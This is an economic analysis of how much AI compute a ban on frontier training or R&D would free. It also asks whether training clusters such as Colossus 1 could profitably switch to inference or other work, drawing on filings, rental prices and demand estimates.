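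OpenAI has filed confidentially for a share sale, so no comparable table exists for it. There is even less evidence on DeepMind. Google's parent company reported $16.8 billion in 2025 on an expense line that consists mostly of shared AI research. That is about 90% of OpenAI's total R&D spending, including salaries. Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence that DeepMind's R&D used around 1 million H100-equivalents, which would be more than 60% of the lab's estimated total.

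### How much of the R&D is final training runs

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, measured the share of R&D compute spending that went to final runs at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Epoch, which published the study, already had an estimate for OpenAI in 2024. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese developers, had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

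The filings supplied the total, and Denain and Wu estimated the part that went to final runs from published details of each model:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A chip's utilization is the fraction of its peak speed that it achieves in practice. The assumed chip, Nvidia's H800, has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 25% utilization, it performs about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour (3,600 seconds). A training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about the size of DeepSeek-V3's, therefore needs 3.4 million chip-hours and costs $6.7 million at $2 per chip-hour.

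Nobody outside the company knows the utilization or the price. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% utilization for the first stage of training and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour, which puts the cost of the same run between $3.6 million and $17 million. They drew 50,000 random combinations of the unknowns and looked at the spread of results. In each draw they applied one price and one utilization to every model, because they reasoned that these depend mostly on the market and the period. Errors therefore do not cancel out across models. The estimates for reinforcement learning are less certain. They assumed lower utilization for it because it consists largely of inference, but the article gives a range of 5% to 20% in one place and 1% to 10% in another.

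Companies pay for a model's development some months before they release it. Denain and Wu therefore compared each company's spending with the models it released one quarter later.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

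The MiniMax figure is uncertain because much of it comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, which is somewhat too low because the total still includes MiniMax's spending on video research. Z.ai's share may be too high because its disclosed spending covers compute it bought from others but omits any R&D on its own machines.

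Companies behind the frontier might devote more of their R&D to final runs, since they can copy what already works and skip the failed experiments. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu draw no conclusion from three companies. If the pattern holds generally, a ban on final runs would free a larger share of the followers' compute than of the leaders'.

These are shares of spending. Final runs account for a larger share of the FLOP, because a dollar of research buys fewer operations than a dollar of final training. Chips sit idle between experiments, and some jobs crash. The difference matters to a regulator who sets limits in FLOP. Spending is the better measure for counting freed chips, because a chip waiting for the next experiment is unavailable to anyone else and the developer still pays for it.

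Anthropic's filing gives the R&D total for a fourth company, one much larger than MiniMax or Z.ai, but doesn't separate training from research. Epoch has little data on the training compute of closed frontier models since early 2025. OpenAI's 9.6% for 2024 is therefore still the only figure for a developer at the frontier.

### The share that a ban would free

The calculation for OpenAI multiplies its fleet at the end of 2025 by the fraction used for R&D (half), then by the share of R&D compute that goes to final training runs. The R&D fraction is from 2025 but the final-run share is from 2024, so the middle row of the table uses MiniMax's higher share as a test.

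| What the restriction stops | Share of OpenAI's fleet | H100-equivalents freed | Range from the fleet's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs, at 9.6% of R&D | 4.8% | 84,000 | 60,000–105,000 |
| Final runs, at 22.6% of R&D | 11.3% | 197,000 | 141,000–247,000 |
| All R&D | 50% | 872,000 | 626,000–1,093,000 |

A ban on final training runs would free about a twentieth of OpenAI's chips, or about a ninth if OpenAI's use of compute resembled MiniMax's. A ban on all R&D would free half. If every displaced chip lost the same amount of income, the R&D ban would cost OpenAI about ten times as much as the ban on final runs. The real ratio is probably higher, because moving ten times as many chips to other work would push down the price of that work.

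By the same method, a ban on final training runs would free about 6% of Anthropic's compute if those runs take 9.6% of its R&D compute. A ban on all the work counted as R&D would free up to 66%. In Larsen and Dean's illustrative example, a company that continues some capabilities research moves 45% of its compute to other uses.

The narrow figure is an average over a year, but final runs come in bursts. If OpenAI did all its final training in three months, the runs would occupy about 335,000 H100-equivalents during those months, or 19% of the fleet. A ban imposed during a run would idle a large cluster at once.

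During a short ban, the developer might not need to find any outside use for those chips. Its own researchers could start using them for experiments the next day, without finding customers or converting much. This is the main reason the narrow restriction costs the developer little money. It is also a reason to doubt how much the restriction restrains the developer, because researchers could speed up the experiments that would improve the next model.

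A long ban on final training runs could free more compute than a short one, because developers run many of their experiments to decide what to put in the next large model. If they expected never to train that model, much of this work would lose its commercial purpose, and they would have reason to cut it themselves. The share of compute freed could then rise from a few percent toward the R&D share, though perhaps not all the way, since some research makes existing models safer or cheaper to run.

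A ban's scope also depends on the compute threshold the law sets. A cap as low as the draft treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP would stop final runs and any experiment of that size or larger. Nobody outside the companies seems to know how their experiments vary in size, so the share of compute that a low cap would free lies somewhere between the first and last rows of the table.

If all five developers divided their compute as OpenAI did, a ban on their R&D would free about 3.1 million H100-equivalents, a fifth of the roughly 16 million running at the end of 2025. That may be a little low, since Anthropic and DeepMind seem to put a larger share of their compute into R&D. A ban on only their final training runs would free about 290,000, or 2%. Epoch estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025, so chip makers sold an average of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents a month. The R&D ban would put nearly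 three months' worth of those sales on the market at once, and the ban on final runs would add about eight days' worth.

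## Testing whether a training cluster can do other work

All but the widest restriction in the earlier table leave inference legal, so the main test of reuse is whether a cluster built to train models can run them for customers instead. The layers of a cluster lose very different amounts of value in the switch.

| Layer | What training needs | What inference needs | After the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
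| Chips | Fast arithmetic, at the same speed across the cluster | Less arithmetic, except to read long prompts | Arithmetic units partly idle |
| Memory | Room for the weights and for each step's working data | Very fast reading of the weights | Memory limits the speed |
| Network between servers | A fast, uniform network joining all the chips | Fast links within a small group of chips | Much of the network idle |
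| Racks and cooling | Removal of heat from tightly packed chips | The same | Reusable as they stand |
| Building | Can tolerate outages, since a run restarts from saved progress | Backup power, because customers notice outages | Backup equipment may be missing |
| Power connection | A large supply that copes with sudden swings | A large, dependable supply | Fully reusable |
| Location | Cheap power and land | Sometimes a particular country | Closed to some customers |

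### Chips and memory

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chips read the model's weights from memory and do a multiplication and an addition with each one.

If a model with 500 billion one-byte weights runs on a server with eight H100 chips, one pass through the weights takes 18.7 milliseconds, because the chips can together read about 26.8 trillion bytes a second from memory. The arithmetic for one token, about 10¹² operations, takes the same chips 0.06 milliseconds. Their arithmetic units would therefore be idle more than 99% of the time.

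Operators reduce this waste by batching. The chips read the weights once and use them to write the next token for many customers together.

| Customers in the batch | Time to read the weights | Time for the arithmetic | Share of peak arithmetic used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.7 ms | 0.06 ms | 0.3% |
| 32 | 18.7 ms | 2 ms | 11% |
| 128 | 18.7 ms | 8 ms | 43% |

Real servers do somewhat worse than this because they must also store and reread each customer's conversation, which limits the batch size. Many newer models use only some of their weights for each token, which lowers both times.

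Training keeps the arithmetic units much busier than generating text does, because the training text already exists and the chips can work on thousands of tokens for each pass through the weights. Reading a customer's prompt is similar, since all of its words are available at once.

A training chip can therefore serve customers, but it has more arithmetic capacity than inference usually needs. Someone buying only for inference would rather spend the money on faster memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100 but larger and faster memory, and eight of them would read the example model from memory in 13 milliseconds. The two chips count as equal in H100-equivalents, but the H200 should hold its value better if training stops.

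### The network

To train a model, developers put copies of it on many groups of chips and give each copy different text. As Glenn Lockwood explains in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (2026), all the copies combine what they have learned after each step before any of them starts the next. Lockwood worked on Microsoft's training clusters before moving to a company that sells data storage. With this method, a run that takes a month on 10,000 chips takes about three days on 100,000.

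That speed puts heavy demands on the network. For the model with 500 billion weights, the adjustments from a single step take up about a terabyte at two bytes each, and every copy has to exchange that much with the others. The chips sit idle until the exchange is complete, so one slow link or chip delays the whole cluster.

A server answering 32 customers with the same model sends out only about seven kilobytes of text a second. Lockwood lists nine network cards in each server at Colossus 1, a large training site in Memphis: eight for the training network and one for all other traffic. Each card can carry 400 gigabits a second. If each server there answered customers on its own, the eight training cards and most of the switches behind them would carry almost no traffic.

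Some models are too big for one server. Lockwood estimates that a very large model OpenAI released in early 2025 needed about 120 chips, or 15 servers, to produce an answer. He infers this from its price, which was 15 times that of OpenAI's mainstream model, assuming the mainstream model fitted on one server. Running a model of that size uses some of the training network, but it doesn't require 100,000 chips to work in step.

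Lockwood also doubts that giant single-network clusters are worth their cost for training. In data from a couple of dozen production runs, he found developers training medium-sized models on medium-sized clusters for hours or days. He thinks companies are still finishing the giant sites mostly because of sunk cost, since they planned them years ago. Two dozen runs is a small sample, and he warned that the talk mixed fact, extrapolation and opinion. But if he is right, the network would lose part of its value even without a restriction, and a ban would not be the cause of that part of an owner's loss.

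Scientific simulation could use the cluster's network better than inference does because, like training, it splits one problem across many chips. But many simulations need 64-bit numbers, which AI chips process far more slowly.

### Racks, building, power and location

Most of the equipment around the chips can be used for other work. In Colossus 1, eight liquid-cooled servers share a rack with a pump unit at its base, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer*. The cooling system removes heat the same way whatever the chips are computing.

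Reliability is a bigger problem. A training run saves its progress regularly, so a developer loses some hours of work in a power cut. If the same cut hits a site that serves customers, their software stops. A developer that saved money on backup power for a training site would have to add it before serving customers from there, or keep spare capacity elsewhere to take over.

Switching a cluster from training to serving customers may make its power supply easier to manage. xAI, which built Colossus 1, originally planned to run it on gas turbines without the grid, but the site's load damaged the turbines, according to *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35* (Owen, 2026), which summarizes a CNBC report. The company turned to the grid and kept gas units and batteries as backup. Training probably contributed to the damage, because thousands of chips pause and restart together. Servers that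 answer separate customers don't pause in sync, so their swings in power use tend to cancel out.

The power connection may be the most valuable part of the data center to a new user, since getting one for a new site can take years. It works equally well for any kind of computing.

Distance from customers adds little delay. A question sent from Frankfurt to Memphis and the first word of the reply spend about a tenth of a second in transit, and the model then takes several seconds to write the rest. Law is a stricter limit. Customers in finance, health care and government increasingly need their computing done in their own region, according to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. An American training site can't serve those who need it done elsewhere.

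### Colossus 1

The best test of whether a training cluster can do other work is a real conversion. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built Colossus in Memphis to train its Grok models. It switched the cluster on in September 2024 after about three months of building (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus*). xAI has since become part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and the original site is now called Colossus 1.

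The company added chips as it could get them, so the site ended up with three kinds. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* cites a breakdown by the Korean firm Mirae Asset Securities of about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. That comes to 250,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat fewer than Epoch AI's count of about 300,000. At Epoch's figures for power per chip, the chips in Mirae's breakdown would draw about 330 megawatts.

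On May 6, 2026, Anthropic, one of xAI's main competitors, announced that it would rent the whole site, with over 220,000 chips and more than 300 megawatts, and have the capacity within the month. It said the capacity would go to paying Claude subscribers. The same day, it doubled the five-hour usage limits of its coding tool on paid plans and raised its limits for software developers.

A month later, Bloomberg reported why SpaceX had been willing to rent out the site. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, and Bug's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*, a Croatian article, summarize the report. SpaceX had wanted to join Colossus 1 and two other campuses, more than ten miles away, into a single training cluster, but delays in the links between them made this difficult. Light needs at least 80 microseconds to cover ten miles of fiber, far longer than it takes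 to cross a hall, and a training step involves many exchanges. Colossus 1's aging network made the problem worse, as did its mixture of chips, because the faster chips had to wait for the slowest.

Engineers call that last problem the straggler effect, and it is easy to exaggerate. If every chip at Colossus 1 gets an equal share of each training step, a GB200, which does the work of about 2.5 H100s, finishes in 40% of the time and idles for the other 60%. The 20,000 GB200s then contribute as much as 20,000 H100s instead of 50,000. This reduces the site's output from 250,000 H100-equivalents to 220,000, a loss of about an eighth. Engineers could recover some of that by giving the faster chips more work. The mix of chips alone can't have ruined the site for training. The distance between campuses and the old network probably mattered more.

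Musk gave a simpler explanation, writing that he was comfortable leasing Colossus 1 because training had already moved to the newer Colossus 2 (Willison 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*). The two accounts are compatible, since a company would naturally move its training away from a site that trains badly. SpaceX also had less need of the chips for its own customers. Bug reported that monthly downloads of the Grok app fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, though a controversy over sexualized images had inflated the January number.

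None of these faults matters much for inference, because H100 servers and GB200 racks can serve different customers without waiting for each other. Anthropic was also unusually well prepared as a tenant, since it already trained and ran Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. Neither company has disclosed what the conversion cost, but Anthropic began using the cluster within weeks of the announcement, which suggests that little had to be rebuilt.

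### The 11% figure

Many accounts of the deal claim that xAI was using only 11% of its computing power. Tom's Hardware applies the number to Colossus 1 and concludes that the other 89% was wasted. Readers could easily take this to mean that nine chips in ten were idle.

According to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*, a person who had seen an internal memo said that xAI's "model FLOPs utilization" had been about 11% in recent weeks. That figure covered all of the company's roughly 500,000 Nvidia chips, not just those in Colossus 1. The measure divides the arithmetic a model strictly requires by the arithmetic the chips could do at their theoretical peak.

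A busy chip can score very low on that measure. In the batching example, a server that writes answers for 32 customers without a break uses 11% of its peak arithmetic, even though none of its chips is idle. Reinforcement learning also lowers the score, because the model spends much of its time writing attempts. An anonymous commenter on Hacker News pointed out that people were confusing this measure with the share of chips in use, and that a lot of reinforcement learning would explain the result. Denain and Wu's low assumptions for reinforcement learning fit that explanation.

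Still, 11% is poor. A researcher at a competing company told The Information that it was "appallingly low", but added that most of xAI's competitors struggle to get past 40%. Some of the shortfall may be idle time, because researchers tend to run a burst of jobs and then stop to study the results. Slow networks, software faults and machines that lag behind the rest would also lower the figure, which doesn't separate these causes.

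Whether chips are idle or just used inefficiently affects how much capacity a restriction would free. If 89% of xAI's chips had been idle, the company could have rented them out without giving up any training. Most of those chips were probably working, though inefficiently, so xAI had to move or stop that work to rent them out. A tenant would also be unlikely to get nine times as much out of the site, because a tenant serving customers would score well below 100% too.

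### What the rent covers

SpaceX's share-sale documents, quoted in Willison (2026), give the price as $1.25 billion a month for capacity in both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. News reports often attribute the whole price to Colossus 1, which makes that site look two or three times as valuable as it probably was. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a comparison of the two companies' filings, reports that the final June version of the documents described about 325,000 chips. The terms have since expanded.

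| Disclosure (2026) | What Anthropic rents | Price | When either side can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's announcement, May 6 | All of Colossus 1, over 220,000 chips | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| SpaceX's prospectus, June 12 | Capacity in Colossus 1 and 2, about 325,000 chips | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, less in the first two months | 90 days' notice, after the first three months |
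| Anthropic's filing, October 26 | More Nvidia capacity, all due by December | About $3.1 billion a month once complete, and at most $120.5 billion in total | 90 days' notice, from January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |

Of the 325,000 chips in the June version, about 105,000 must have been in Colossus 2. Anthropic's Tom Brown described the Colossus 2 capacity as GB200s in a post reprinted in HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*. On that basis, Anthropic was renting between 510,000 and 560,000 H100-equivalents at $3.00 to $3.40 an hour each. Denain and Wu assumed $1.50 to $3 an hour for an older chip. Mirae Asset estimated that Colossus 1 alone could bring in $5–6 billion a year, compared with $15 billion for the whole contract. Colossus 1 was evidently still worth a lot to a tenant, despite its mixed chips and aging network.

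The termination terms make it much less certain that Anthropic will pay the $120.5 billion maximum. According to CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*, Musk described the original deal as a 180-day lease that either side could then end with 90 days' notice. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the compute back. Under the October terms, if Anthropic gave notice as early as it could, the agreements would end between April and June 2027. It would have paid $12 billion to $22 billion from December onward, or 10% to 18% of the maximum. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that the terms stayed the same when Anthropic amended its filing on November 10, and that Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable.

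In late May, Securities and Exchange Commission staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered publishing its agreements with Anthropic in full. SpaceX replied, in a letter quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, that it could "easily" redeploy the capacity to other customers. It had an incentive to say so, because companies must publish contracts on which their business substantially depends. SpaceX based its confidence on the shortage of frontier AI compute, which a restriction on training might end.

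### SpaceX's third quarter

SpaceX makes its AI money mainly by renting computing capacity to Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI, another model developer, according to Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026). Revenue in its AI segment, which it now calls Super Intelligence, rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $7.56 billion in the third, as Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. The segment also includes Grok, the social network X and the coding company Cursor.

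One buyer, which SpaceX identifies only as Customer B, provided 34.5% of the company's total revenue, or about $5 billion. Bloomberg identified the buyer as Anthropic, according to Business Today. If that is right, Anthropic's rent was about two thirds of the AI segment's revenue. Google reportedly pays around $920 million a month.

It is harder to say whether the AI segment made a profit. SpaceX's operating income was $2.79 billion, of which its satellite internet business earned $2.37 billion, leaving about $0.4 billion for the space and AI segments together. In the second quarter those two segments had lost about $1.8 billion, including $1.26 billion in AI, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. So the rentals seem to have brought the AI segment close to profit or into it. The company as a whole spent $19.6 billion on new equipment and buildings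 in the quarter, nearly four times what Customer B paid.

### Why Colossus 1 is weak evidence about a ban

Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* argues that the Anthropic deal proves the computing infrastructure has commercial value whatever models run on it. The deal does prove that a training site can switch to other work quickly and at a good price, but it is much weaker evidence about what owners would lose under a ban.

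SpaceX voluntarily moved Colossus 1 to a new use because the value in that use (*V*₁ in the earlier formula) looked higher than the value in training (*V*₀). A ban would force owners to convert clusters where *V*₀ is higher, including the uniform, modern ones that train well. Those would probably be easier to convert than Colossus 1 because their chips are newer and have more memory, but their owners would give up more value.

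SpaceX also kept training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while Anthropic used Colossus 1, so it lost little or no research by renting out the older site. Under a ban on frontier training, it would have had to find tenants for both sites.

Some of SpaceX's rental income may depend on the work that a restriction would stop, because its tenants include AI developers. Anthropic, a frontier developer that rents Colossus 1, spent most of its compute budget in early 2026 on work other than serving customers. If a restriction stopped its research, Anthropic could serve many more customers with chips it already had, and might not need Colossus 1. Whether other tenants would replace it depends on demand. The published terms also don't seem to prevent Anthropic from training on the rented chips. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reported that Reflection AI was still training its models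 when it leased capacity from SpaceX.

### Chips that can only run models

The owner of Colossus 1 can switch its chips back to training at any time. Chip makers also sell inference-only processors, which are much harder to use for training.

A chip built for inference may not be precise enough for training. Training adjusts each weight by tiny amounts, many thousands of times. An 8-bit whole number can take only 256 values, so if the adjustments are smaller than the gap between two values, rounding erases them and the model doesn't learn. A finished model can often run on such numbers with little loss of quality, so an inference chip can leave out most of the hardware for more precise arithmetic. Training also needs extra memory for each step's working data and fast links to thousands of other chips, and an inference chip may lack both.

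Groq, an American chip company, went furthest in this direction. Its first processor stores weights in about 230 megabytes of extremely fast memory on the chip itself, compared with the 80 gigabytes attached to an H100. Holding the 500-billion-weight model would take more than 2,000 of these chips, but they could write answers very quickly. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025. Amazon once made separate chips for inference, called Inferentia, and for training, called Trainium, but Anthropic both trains and runs Claude on Trainium.

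An owner of inference-only chips would lose little from a ban on training, because *V*₀ and *V*₁ are nearly the same. The ban might still hurt, since converted training chips would compete for the same customers. Over time, owners who expected the ban to last would probably replace worn-out training chips with cheaper inference-only ones. The three Berkeley professors' plan would require that change.

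Chips labeled "inference-only" can still help with training. They can't easily adjust a model's weights, but they can generate the attempts that a model learns from in reinforcement learning, and a much smaller set of training chips could then update the weights. H100-equivalents measure only peak speed, so a total in those units doesn't show how much of the world's chip stock could return to training after a restriction ended.

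### Bitcoin mines turned into AI sites

Bitcoin miners have already made a much harder conversion. Their machines compute a single function, SHA-256, trillions of times a second. The chips can't do anything else, so they are useless for AI training or inference.

Mining takes a lot of cheap electricity, so bitcoin miners had secured land, substations and grid connections years before AI developers began competing for them. In 2024, the American mining company Core Scientific signed 12-year contracts to use sites where it had mined bitcoin to host Nvidia chips for the cloud company CoreWeave. In November 2025, IREN, another miner, agreed to provide Microsoft with AI computing from its campus in Childress, Texas, for about $9.7 billion over five years.

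The conversion was expensive because little else could be reused. A mining hall is often a simple shed with large fans, and the miner can switch off its machines when power is scarce. AI servers need liquid cooling, backup power, fast fiber connections and floors that can carry heavy racks, so the owner has to build something close to a new data center and fill it with new chips. Switching a training cluster to inference keeps the chips, cooling, building and power, and wastes mainly part of the network.

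The miners' experience is closer to what AI data centers would face if a government restricted inference as well as training. Most AI chips would then have few permitted uses, and the power connection would be the main thing left to sell. It might sell for less than the miners' connections did, because the buyers who made those so valuable were AI companies.

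## Finding paying uses for the freed capacity

Anthropic rented Colossus 1 when chips were scarce and no government was restricting training. Under a restriction, many owners would look for customers at the same time. A ban on all R&D at the five largest developers would free about 3.1 million H100-equivalents at end-2025 levels, and a ban on only their final training runs would free about 290,000. Owners could offer that capacity to people who use existing AI models, to ordinary cloud customers or to scientists.

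### Is inference short of chips?

AI companies were clearly short of computing capacity in spring 2026. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reported that Anthropic made subscribers use up their limits faster at peak hours. OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, while weekly users of its coding assistant, Codex, climbed to four million. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) reported that Anthropic's peak hours were 1 pm to 7 pm London time, when Europe and the Americas are both at work, and that Anthropic lifted the restrictions after renting Colossus 1.

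That shortage was partly a choice. Anthropic rationed its customers during a half-year in which it spent at most 34% of its compute budget on serving users, including free ones. If a ban shifted the rest of its compute to customers, its serving capacity would nearly triple. OpenAI, which split its compute evenly between serving customers and other work in 2025, would double its own. The shortage could disappear as soon as the ban began, and data center owners would then depend on how fast demand grew.

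Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the world's newest Nvidia chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Those chips made up about 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They could generate 20 billion tokens a second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, but only 500 million with 128,000 tokens of input. Coding agents make long requests because they reread files and their own earlier steps before each answer.

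AI providers worldwide process about 5 billion tokens a second, including input, according to an estimate that Epoch AI quotes. The newest chips alone could handle that if requests were short or medium-length, so any shortage is in long requests from agents. Epoch AI also finds that inference capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year, while the available proxies for demand grow about tenfold. It calls these estimates highly uncertain. Token counts also don't reflect model size, so if small models handle a rising share of tokens, demand for chips is growing more slowly than the token count.

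### What the chips rent for

Rental prices are a more direct test. The H100 rented for close to $8 an hour in early 2024, and its price then fell by more than half. Until late 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, most people in the industry expected rents for older chips to keep falling steeply as newer ones arrived. Rents rose instead, and by spring 2026 customers had booked all the new capacity due before August or September.

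Sources measure GPU rents differently. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October 2026 an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in completed deals and $3.53 in advertisements. Each row below therefore compares only prices of the same kind.

| Chip and kind of price | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contracts | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | +38% |
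| B200, short-term index | $2.31 (early March 2026) | $4.95 (mid-April 2026) | +114% |
| H100, Nebius's list price | $3.85 (September 2026) | $4.50 (October 2026) | +17% |
| B300, Nebius's list price | $7.85 (September 2026) | $9.50 (October 2026) | +21% |
| B200 and B300, SpaceX's short-term offers for small clusters | $15–15.50 | $10–12 (November 2026) | −20% to −35% |

The B200 and B300 belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100 and H200. The contract prices come from SemiAnalysis via IntuitionLabs, and the index prices come from the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz. The new rates for Nebius, which rents out AI computing, come from Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

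Rents for older chips rose too. In October, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz calculated that H200 rents had risen 160% since January and H100 rents 35%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year. Nvidia's interim chief executive said in November that customers renewing multiyear rentals of the H100 generation were agreeing to pay up to twice their original rate (Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026)). Nvidia has an interest in publicizing this because it sells the chips, but the independent indexes moved in the same direction.

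The last row of the table is the first clear sign of weakness. SpaceX's cut came to light on November 25 in a SemiAnalysis note to investors, described in CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026). According to the note, Anthropic may not renew its rental of about 50,000 H200s after mid-2027, and SpaceX was already offering them to others from early 2027 at about $5 an hour. Neither company has confirmed this, and Musk says Anthropic wants more capacity.

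New Street Research, another firm of analysts, thinks SpaceX was bringing small customers' prices into line with what Anthropic and Google already paid, and doesn't consider the cut a collapse. Alderson's figures for Google's contract support this. At $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, Google pays about $11.50 per chip-hour, which is within the new range of $10 to $12.

The market shows other signs of softening in places. CafeF reports that parts of Asia have surplus capacity, partly because of new American limits on chip exports. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026), a bearish investment newsletter, cites a CNBC report that Microsoft is cutting the number of smaller cloud companies it rents from.

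Musk's explanation of the price cut is more troubling for the reuse argument than the cut itself. He said that rents are falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips and rising, sometimes a lot, for large clusters set up for high-bandwidth training, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”*, 2026). Musk has an interest in describing his large clusters as scarce, but if he is right, some of the rent that large sites earn in late 2026 is a training premium that a restriction would remove. Today's rents are therefore an upper estimate of *V*₁, the income a chip earns in its best permitted use.

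### Would customers keep paying for a frozen model?

The main objection to relying on inference is that customers pay for the newest models. If nobody is allowed to train better ones, demand might grow more slowly than its current 10 times a year, or shrink.

Users leave old models quickly. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, reported in mid-2025 that Claude Sonnet 4 had won 45% of Anthropic's users within a month of its release, while the older Sonnet 3.5 had fallen from 83% to 16%. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model until August 2025, it said 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Free users could no longer pick it, so that figure overstates how unpopular it was.

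Anthropic charged the same price per token for Sonnet 4 as for Sonnet 3.5, so customers had no reason to stay with the older model. Their switching shows that they prefer a better model at the same price. It doesn't show that they would stop using Sonnet 4 if nothing replaced it. During a freeze, every AI company's customers would have to choose between the current model, a worse one, or none.

There is better evidence that new models bring new demand. Tunguz found that every jump in the B200's rental price since September 2025 coincided with or followed a major model release. But developers release models so often that almost any jump would fall close to a release. Part of the increase also came from a preference for newer hardware. He notes that GPT-5.5 needs the B200's larger memory, and the gap between the hourly rents of the B200 and the older H200 widened from $0.28 to $1.80 in the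 same six weeks.

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, writes in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) that more capable models make better products possible, and those products create more usage. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, attributes the 2026 crunch to essentially one use, software development, which took off suddenly. I take the two together to mean that once a model becomes good enough for a kind of work, demand from that work rises sharply.

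If demand grows in such bursts, a freeze would prevent the next burst in any field where today's models fall just short. This is a serious argument that switching data cannot settle.

Use of today's models is still spreading. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Only about 47% of software developers used AI every day in mid-2025, and most of those used it far less than Meta's employees did. Epoch AI calculates that if all the daily users had used AI as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would have needed between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The newest chips could generate only 500 million a second on long requests, so software developers alone might fill that capacity with existing tools.

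Price changes fit this. Nvidia said in November that the price of tokens had fallen nearly 60% since May, yet chip rents rose over much of that time, so usage must have grown faster than prices fell. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* finds that the cheapest open-weight model of a given ability completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs, and argues that demand for open-weight models keeps older chips useful. Ornn sells data on chip prices and helps broker rentals, so it gains from an active market. Developers were also releasing new models throughout this period, so none of the growth happened under conditions like a freeze.

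The table shows roughly how long demand would take to catch up, at different growth rates, if a ban on R&D doubled the capacity a developer could offer. This is for a developer whose supply just met demand before the ban, with prices unchanged.

| Growth in demand per year | If no new chips arrive | If supply also keeps growing 3.4 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.6 months | 7.7 months |
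| 5 times | 5.2 months | 22 months |
| 3.4 times | 6.8 months | Never |
| 2 times | 12 months | Never |

If demand kept growing at its recent pace, it would fill the freed chips within a year. If a freeze cut that growth to 3.4-fold a year, demand would never fill the extra capacity while construction continued at its present rate. Cloud companies would cancel orders rather than keep building at that rate, and much of the loss would then fall on chip makers and builders.

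A chip's income would decline even in a healthy market. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. Once supply caught up with demand, that would tend to cut an older chip's rent by about a third a year, so an H100 renting for $2.74 today would earn about $1.23 in two years. Owners can't easily insure against this decline. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that two large exchanges plan to offer futures contracts on chip rents, which would let owners lock in a price, but regulators had not approved them by November.

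### Advertising, recommendations and ordinary cloud work

Much AI compute is already used for commercial work unrelated to frontier models. Epoch AI's middle estimates of how Meta and Google divide their chips imply that, at the end of 2025, the two companies used about 1.6 million H100-equivalents to choose posts, videos and advertisements for users, and Google's outside cloud customers used another 1.1 million. Both numbers rest on the same rough guesses as the estimates for the two companies' labs.

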